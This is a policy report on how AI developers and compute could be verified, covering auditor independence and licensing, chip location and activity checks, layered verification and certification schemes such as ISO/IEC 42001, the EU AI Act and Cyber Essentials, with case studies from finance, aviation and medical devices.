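Scholl fears that competing AI auditors would face the same pressure as the rating agencies, whose clients could switch to a more compliant agency. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's study of corporate bond ratings provides direct evidence for this worry. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

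Competition normally improves a product because customers leave bad suppliers. It may not improve audits this way, because the developer chooses the auditor and may prefer a lenient result. The public also relies on the audit and wants an accurate result, but has no say in the choice.

Supporters of licensing would keep private auditors but have the government decide who may act as one. Auditors could then compete on cost and technical skill, while the threat of losing their licence would discourage them from competing on leniency. Licensing also suits governments that can't hire enough specialists to do the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues favour a version of it, partly because private auditors can adapt faster than a government agency.

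The financial examples show, however, that a licence is not enough. American regulators had officially recognised the main rating agencies since 1975, and had written their ratings into rules on what banks and funds could hold. That recognition made the ratings more valuable but no more accurate, and made it harder for new agencies to compete. Andersen's accountants were licensed too. Licensing would help only if the licensing body regularly checked auditors' work and was willing to revoke a large firm's licence.

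Licensing could also make a shortage of auditors worse. METR lists 25 technical staff, and it has sent six people to Anthropic while taking on work at OpenAI. If a government licensed only organisations of METR's quality, developers might have to wait months for an audit, and the government would be reluctant to suspend one of the few auditors it had licensed. A lower standard would let more firms qualify, but those firms would be less likely to find problems.

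### Paying and checking the auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For those plants:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
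- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the four changes came together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

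A government could copy this by charging AI developers a levy and assigning auditors from a licensed pool. Brundage and colleagues want other payment models explored urgently, along with a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Random assignment would be less effective with only four or five qualified auditors, since a developer would soon know them all. Checking an auditor's work would also be slower, because repeating an AI audit may take months, while a second technician can measure the same chimney in an afternoon.

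An auditor who takes no fee still depends on the company for access. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, yet its staff kept future invitations in mind when they edited their report. An evaluator would be freer to criticise a company if the law, rather than the company, determined whether the evaluator could return.

Accreditation is a way to check that auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities such as security or biology, so that a firm good at testing chatbots could not present itself as an expert on the theft of model weights. Before approving an auditor, an accrediting body could test whether it finds planted faults, which would give the people who rely on its audits better evidence of its competence than a list of qualifications.

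Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 in response to Enron and other scandals. The same law barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The AI version would be a nonprofit that writes standards, subject to government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

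The PCAOB examines the auditor's files for a sample of completed audits to see whether the evidence supports the opinion. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence, compared with 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. The accounts in those cases were not necessarily wrong, and inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so these are not error rates for auditing as a whole. Even so, the inspections provide information that no one has about AI audits, and audit firms know that their own results will become public.

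Auditors can cheat their inspectors as well. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid a $50 million penalty after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. A PCAOB employee had leaked the lists to former colleagues who had joined KPMG, and the firm used them to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. An AI oversight body could reduce this risk by choosing audits for inspection at random and at the last minute, and by requiring auditors to lock their files as soon as they publish their reports.

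The auditor's files alone may not be enough to check an AI audit. Unlike a company's old invoices, the audited model may have been changed or withdrawn by the time an inspector wants to repeat a test. Somebody would have to keep an exact copy of the model, with the auditor's logs, somewhere neither the developer nor the auditor controls. Developers will resist this because the copy would contain the weights they most want to protect.

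## Compute controls that have not yet been relied on

Auditors who want to rule out a hidden training run need reliable records of what a company's chips have been doing. Compute controls could supply those records, but most of the technical ones are still prototypes or proposals, and the most widespread one checks only a chip's location.

### Checking where a chip is

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips through resellers and shell companies in other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected.

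The most promising way to track chips is to time a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after *t* seconds puts the chip within this distance of the server:

*d* = *ct* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

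When a server estimates a chip's distance from how long it takes to reply, a smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, this makes the method harder to fool than GPS, though less precise. A smuggler who copied the chip's key could still answer from another computer near the server, and an honest data centre with a slow connection could fail the check. But a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

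Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared timed signals with other location checks, including video inspections and inventory software. They judged only timed signals and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than timed signals did. These simulations don't show how often a real system would detect smuggled chips.

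Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks are meant to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, not to stop it completely. A fairly poor check could do both. A check that flagged only one smuggled chip in ten would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one in a shipment of 29, unless the smugglers had a trick that worked for the whole shipment.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, which already covered more than 100,000 chips. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines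 attached*.

These chips will build an operating record, but mostly with honest customers. A smuggled chip may never connect, and Nvidia would then have to find out whether it was broken, in storage or in another country. The US government could measure the detection rate by secretly arranging for a cloud company to move 100 chips, then counting how many the software flagged.

### The Chip Security Act

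The United States may soon require location checks by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would accept timed signals, inspections or sworn statements from companies as tracking. Sworn statements are much weaker evidence than the other two, because a company willing to smuggle chips would probably also be willing to lie about it.

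In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). "Infeasible" is now hard to defend given Nvidia's own software, but "untested" still fairly describes how well the checks would work against determined smugglers.

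The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, as Asianet Newsable reported in *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but Congress had not yet passed this one.

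### Checking what a chip is doing

A chip in a permitted data centre can still train a forbidden model, so inspectors also need to know what the chip is doing. One approach is to have the chip sign a record of its own activity. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. At startup, the chip checks that its software carries the manufacturer's signature. It can then run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and sign a report of which software ran. The industry calls this confidential computing, and customers already use it to process private data on rented machines.

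*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They showed that several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks regulators and companies could use this method at scale today for commercial models.

The secure modes of current chips are less suitable for rival states. Researchers have broken these modes, and Harack warns against relying on them to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. Ansari also reported in April that existing versions could not yet cover a job spread over several chips, while the largest training runs use thousands.

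Inspectors could instead attach their own devices around the chips. A network tap, for example, intercepts the data that chips send each other. Inspectors could use it to check an operator's account of its work:

1. The tap stores a short fingerprint of the data, which does not reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them.
2. The operator later gives the data, along with the code and model it says it used, to a secure computer that both sides trust.
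3. The computer confirms that the data match the fingerprint.
4. It runs randomly chosen stretches of the work again and compares the results with the data.

If the operator has lied about 5% of the stretches of a job, re-running 59 stretches chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one lie. That number is the same whether the job lasts a day or a year, so checking a sample takes far less computation than repeating the whole job.

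Recognising a lie is harder, partly because chips can give slightly different results each time they do the same work, as they may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater could try to hide violations among them. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass these checks as an unsolved problem. If inspectors recognised only half of the false stretches they re-ran, they would need to re-run 119 stretches to have the same 95% chance.

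Sampling declared work also cannot detect work that the operator left out. Power meters could help reveal it, but if inspectors could predict the power use of declared work only to within 5%, an operator with 100,000 chips could secretly use about 5,000 of them. Baker and colleagues list better predictions as another open problem.

Inspectors also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari reports that software has done this with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody was trying to disguise the work in those tests. Ansari also says no published study shows how often power monitoring alone misclassifies other computing as AI training.

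### Licences and off-switches

Some proposals would let an authority stop a chip as well as monitor it. The chip would need a signed licence that expires after a set time or amount of computing, and it would slow down or stop unless the authority renewed the licence.

Ansari describes a design in which 10,000 small circuits spread across a chip would each check its licence and control some essential function. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add less than 0.5% to the 80 billion on an H100. In another design, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold a product that unlocks chip features for a fee, which suggests the basic idea is practical. However, Intel's product did not have to withstand a hostile government.

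Licensing mistakes would also do more harm than mistakes in location checks. A false alarm about a chip's location leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a licensing error could shut down a hospital's computers. If 100,000 chips each checked their licence once a day and one check in a million failed by mistake, there would be about 37 wrongful shutdowns a year.

The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a chip. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect.

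### From paper to pilots

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related controls on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table compares some of those ratings with the controls' status in early December.

| Control | Ansari's rating | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks with timed signals | Near-term | Nvidia's software, which uses communication delays, covers more than 100,000 chips |
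| Records signed by the chip | Needs research before governments can rely on it | In commercial use to protect data; demonstrated with an AI developer |
| Re-running sampled work | Needs research | Pilot on one rack of chips |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough checks | Data centres already have meters; methods for checking AI work are in development |
| Secure counting of operations on the chip | Needs research | Chips have counters, but for debugging |
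| Licences and off-switches | Needs research | Designs on paper |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Proposal only |

Ansari observes that the controls states would most need for a treaty are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters and similar features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would leave fewer opportunities to require the controls at the factory.

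Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots under way in the summer of 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that re-runs sampled work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and invited a government-funded red team to attack it. The red team controls the test plan, so Lucid can't choose only attacks that its equipment will survive. The red team also publishes its results, including failures.

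These pilots are a good start, but Amodo does not give a detection rate for either. They are also small. A rack usually holds a few dozen chips at most, while an international agreement might have to cover data centres with thousands of chips running for months. Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims they most need to check. A fairly simple one would be that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones.

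### Six layers of verification

Even a perfect monitor in one data centre could not show that a state had no other data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into confirming that declared computing follows the rules and confirming that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. They propose six layers of checks.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Clearest view of what the chips do | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that rivals may not trust |
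| Network taps | Some versions work with existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Works with existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to do it alone | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

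The layers that depend on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how effective they would be. If 100 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. A government could push both figures close to zero by frightening everyone into silence.

For the technical layers, Baker and colleagues call for investment, pilots and red teams. AI companies could volunteer to host pilots, or work with government AI security institutes on them. The red teams could come from companies and intelligence agencies, or from a public contest run by NIST.

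### How much several checks add

Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent. If that is right, a combination of layers could be much stronger than any single one. For example, if three independent checks each miss 30% of violations, all three would miss only 2.7% (0.3³) of them.

One shared weakness would remove most of this benefit. If a common cause defeats every check in a fraction *c* of attempts, and otherwise each of *k* checks independently misses a fraction *m*, the combined miss rate is:

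*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*^*k*

If a common-cause failure occurs in 10% of attempts, the three checks together miss 12.4% of attempts (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027). Doubling the number of checks to six would lower the miss rate only to 10.1%. Keeping three checks but halving common-cause failures to 5% would lower it to 7.6%.

Testing the checks separately would hide the problem. Each would appear to miss 37% of violations, and an inspector who assumed they were independent would expect all three to miss only 5%. Red teams should therefore attack the three checks together.

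These controls could fail together from a common cause. If the same trusted computer analyses data from both the network taps and the power meters, a cheater who compromises that computer defeats both. A hidden data centre would have neither taps nor meters, so inspectors would have to find it through intelligence, whistleblowers or missing chips.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If three independent checks each raise a false alarm at 5% of honest sites, 14% of honest sites will trigger at least one. Inspectors could wait until two checks agree, which would cut false alarms to 0.7% of honest sites. But they would miss 21.6% of violations instead of 2.7%, even if the checks fail independently.

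### What states could verify now and later

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 which AI agreements states could verify immediately and which only after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
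| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that shares chips or knowledge must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Weapons remain difficult to inspect because they move around and governments will not want foreigners to examine them.

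Effort would make the most difference in data centres. Harack and colleagues think separate devices, such as network taps, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside AI chips would take several years.

Their estimates deliberately use pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, which would force inspectors to cover far more sites. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

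The estimates are judgements about equipment that mostly did not exist when the researchers made them. A "yes" means they see a workable way to build a system, but it doesn't give a precise detection rate. The five-year figure also assumes serious effort, and pilots on a few racks probably fall well short of that.

### China's fear of back doors

A state may distrust a compute control because somebody else could use it too effectively. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reported that in the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to ask about back doors, which are hidden ways to get into a device or control it. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the agency demanded documents about a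 back door it claimed was in the H20.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips contain any of these and argued that building in a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The denial may well be true, but China can't confirm it because nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it.

Nvidia's post treated software differently if customers knew about it and could choose whether to use it. When the company launched its location software in December 2025, Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that it had no kill switch. A year later, some customers must now use the software. They might reasonably wonder whether a future American law could require Nvidia to add a kill switch as well.

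### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning in its post. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, and planned to keep copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Nvidia says researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the back door undermined users' confidence.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this comparison, and its account omits that the Clipper chip's best-known flaw let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published the flaw in 1994. Investigators therefore could not rely on the chip, and few customers wanted to buy it. The government had effectively given up on it by 1996.

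The Clipper chip precedent applies most directly to licences, because whoever issues them gains power over other people's computers. It is less relevant to location checks, which reveal roughly where a chip is but nothing about the data on it. The National Security Agency, which designed the Clipper chip, also kept the chip's cipher secret until 1998, so most experts could not examine it. Designers of compute controls can avoid that mistake by publishing their designs.

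### Open designs and joint inspection

If designers published their plans, the states and companies under inspection could look for back doors themselves. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for the part of a chip that protects its keys and checks its software. Ansari describes a proposal to use such a design in a separate processor that would monitor an AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure and erase its secrets if somebody broke in. Chinese and American engineers could both attack the design before either government relied on it, much as rival cryptographers attacked the candidates for AES.

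A published design does not show that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its design. Rivals could take apart randomly chosen devices, as arms-control researchers have proposed for warhead detectors, or manufacture the devices together. Joint manufacture is more realistic for network taps and sensors than for AI chips, because older factories with less sensitive technology can make taps and sensors.

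Rivals would also need somewhere to re-run each other's work. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, maintain and guard. Each side could send in encrypted data, and only the result of the check would come out. This secrecy would also benefit the inspectors, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

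Open designs and joint inspection would not make a device unbreakable. Ansari argues that states should instead ask for tamper evidence, which means that a device must show if someone has broken into it but need not keep a government out. This standard is easier to meet, but it helps only if inspectors return soon enough to see the damage and other states are willing to act on it.

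## Certification under new standards

Most people who depend on an AI system will never inspect a chip or read an audit report, but they may see a certificate. To rely on that certificate, they have to trust several organisations they have probably never heard of.

### The chain behind a certificate

A standards body writes the requirements. A certifier, usually a private company, checks whether a client meets them and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks the certifier. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the EU, where each country has a single accreditation body, a nonprofit public authority. It assesses certifiers against standards written for them, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those that certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products.

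A management-system certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year during that time. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the client falls short, and the accreditation body can do the same to the accreditation of a certifier that falls short. Both work from samples, so an accreditation body may watch a certifier at work for a few days and never see most of its clients.

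In a new field, parts of the chain may not exist yet. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, came out in December 2023. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what its certifiers must be able to do, came out only in July 2025. Certifiers were already issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by then. Anthropic, for example, obtained one in January 2025.

### A process, a product or a set of tests

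An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI. It is evidence that the company has put people in charge of AI risks, assesses those risks and follows its own procedures. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous advice. The company also chooses the scope, which may be a single product or department, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the system they are buying.

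The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of each "high-risk" system before it goes on sale. Jacobs and colleagues explain that providers of AI used in education, employment or law enforcement assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, must use a notified body (a certifier that a government has authorised for this work) unless they fully apply the official European standards. If a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the CE mark on the product.

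The EU AI Act treats AI built into products such as medical devices as high-risk only if existing product rules already require an outside assessment, so the classification misses risks that come from the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software whose advice could lead to a patient's death. Medical device law puts this software in the highest risk class but exempts it from outside assessment because it is custom-made and not an implant. As a result, the Act does not classify the AI in it as high-risk.

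Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a free testing toolkit, in 2022. A company runs technical tests of properties such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about its processes and receives a report, but there is no pass mark. Seth and Sankarapu rated AI Verify the best match between claims and evidence among the seven instruments they examined closely, though like other behavioural tests it can't rule out a hidden objective.

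| | Who checks | What a relying party can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier | The organisation has procedures for AI risk and follows them | Whether any particular system is safe |
| EU conformity assessment | Often the provider, sometimes a notified body | Somebody has compared this system with the Act's requirements | Whether that somebody was independent |
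| AI Verify report | The company, or a tester it hires | The system got these results on these tests | Whether the results are good enough, and how it behaves elsewhere |

### Where European certification stands

The EU had planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026, but neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some systems may never need an assessment, because a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model as long as the design stays the same.

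One standard, for the quality management systems of AI providers, is finished. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, announced its publication. The standard became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, after the European Commission cited it in the EU's official journal. The citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Before citing a standard, the Commission reviews whether it reflects the law accurately, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

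Providers can't simply use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The British certifier BSI compared the international standard with the Act and found that it doesn't cover some of the Act's requirements, such as a strategy for complying with the law (BSI (2026)). The European standard for AI risk management, a harder subject than quality management, was still a draft out for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)).

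Certifiers are further along than the authorities that must authorise them. In *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI*, the certifier DEKRA describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the EU AI Act, for biometric systems, and BSI advertises a similar accreditation in *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*. Accreditation shows only that a certifier is competent, though Biometric Update reported DEKRA's as official authorisation. A national authority must also notify the European Commission, and only notified bodies may carry out the third-party assessments the Act requires (Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*). As of June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

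Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May that governments might not begin designating bodies to assess AI until early 2027. It expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches. Its members have an interest in easier designation, but the timetable supports their concern. The new law lets existing product certifiers assess AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect.

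The Act's high-risk rules have therefore probably produced almost no certificates. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for some of their services, but there seems to be no reliable public total. Even a large total would be weak evidence that certified companies cause less harm. To study that, researchers need a scheme that has run for years and has records of what happened to its members.

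### Cyber Essentials and its insurance claims

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common, unsophisticated cyberattacks. To earn the certificate, an organisation must have five basic controls in place, such as installing security updates and limiting who can use which accounts. At the basic level it fills in a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. At the higher level, called Plus, an assessor also tests its systems. Both certificates last a year.

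The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, cites a figure for 2022, when certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, gives a later figure of 92%, from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that this data proved the scheme made organisations more secure (UK government).

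Organisations choose whether to certify, so differences between certified and uncertified organisations don't prove that certification caused them. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and these are unlikely to be typical. Certified organisations rated their worry about falling victim to a cyberattack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for those that had never certified. Certified organisations also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluators acknowledged that these organisations may already have been more inclined towards security, though they also suspected that the answer reflected overconfidence.

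A made-up example shows how much it could matter that careful firms are more likely to certify. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 10%, and that 90% of certified firms are careful, compared with 30% of the rest. Even if certification changes nothing, certified firms will claim in 1.9% of years and the others in 7.3%, a gap of 74%. If the controls also halve the claims of every firm that certifies, the gap grows to 87%. If a government then made certification compulsory because of the 87% gap, claims from the newly certified firms would fall by only half.

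Self-selection is unlikely to explain all of the real gap, though. In this example, even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the gap would be 90%, short of the real 92%. There is also separate evidence that the controls work. In a 2015 study by Jose Such and colleagues, cited in the evaluation, the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, and none were mitigated without them. Cyber Essentials probably reduces claims, but by less than the headline figure.

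A customer choosing between two suppliers needs to know which is safer, but not whether certification made it safer or careful firms tend to get certified. A government deciding whether to require certification does need to know the effect of the scheme itself. The best evidence might come from the 35% of certified organisations that first certified mainly because government contracts required it. If their claims fell after they certified, self-selection would be a much weaker explanation.

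The survey also offers a rare comparison between a management certificate and actual safeguards. It included 53 organisations that held a certificate under ISO 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result suggests that a well-managed process doesn't guarantee basic controls such as software updates.

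### Two certifiers with long records

The FAA had been certifying aircraft, including the Boeing 777, for almost 60 years when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development without the knowledge of key FAA engineers. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a fault of this kind within four seconds. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld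 the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

Delegation is defensible because the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part itself, and most airliners approved this way have been extremely safe. But the employees who checked the MAX for the FAA worked for Boeing, which was racing to catch up with Airbus. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

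The FAA was also slow to ground the MAX. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company founded in 1872, certified the quality system of the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) from 1997. TÜV Rheinland was independent of PIP, although PIP paid it, as is usual. For most of the following decade, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

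TÜV Rheinland had inspected PIP's factory eight times and announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone. With an independent 30% chance of exposing the fraud at each visit, the inspectors would have had a 94% chance of exposing it over eight visits. But PIP could prepare for every visit in the same way, so the eighth was hardly more likely to succeed than the first. Periodic checks provide much less assurance than one would expect from their number if the client knows when they will happen and what the inspector will ask to see.

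A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved gel. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to examine such records, test the implants or arrive unannounced, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. EU law now requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit to makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

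Both organisations had earned their reputations largely by checking companies that wanted to comply, or at least did not conceal what mattered, so their long records were poor evidence of how they would handle a client that withheld a test result or hid its materials. Europe's product certifiers will bring similar reputations to AI. Their experience of reviewing quality systems is useful, but nobody has shown how often they would notice that a developer had omitted its worst test results from the file.

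### Certifying outcomes

Surgeons' reports of ruptured breast implants revealed problems that eight inspections of the manufacturer PIP's quality system had missed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI certifiers should likewise look at what happens after people start using a system. They compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits anyone, so a company could satisfy all the main ones with a product that helps nobody.

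One proposal is a certificate with several tiers, modelled partly on LEED, the rating system for green buildings. The lowest tier would rest on evidence that many developers already have, such as safety tests and incident records, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good results in real use. A body independent of the AI industry would do the assessing, and certifiers would be checked regularly to confirm that they reach the same verdict on similar cases.

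Certification could spread without a law requiring it. SOC 2, an American standard for how service companies protect customer data, became almost compulsory because large customers refused to buy without it. Investors might welcome something similar for AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capitalists in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

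Critics object that nobody can yet measure most of these outcomes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that developers already collect much of the evidence, which now needs to be standardised and verified by outsiders. This is persuasive for a tool that reads X-rays, because a hospital can count the tumours it misses within months, but much less so for rare disasters, since a certifier would have no outcomes to examine until one happened. Even after more than ten years of use and with real claims data, it is still unclear how much of the difference in claims the Cyber Essentials certificate causes.

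### Certificates under unfinished standards

Another objection is that a certificate issued under an immature standard gives buyers more confidence than is justified, because they see that a product is certified and rarely ask how good the standard is. Buyers can already make this mistake with some certificates. TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, sells an assessment of how ready a product is for the AI Act. According to a notice on PresseBox, the resulting certificate does not replace the legal declaration of conformity or entitle the maker to use the CE mark, but a customer who sees only the certificate may not know that.

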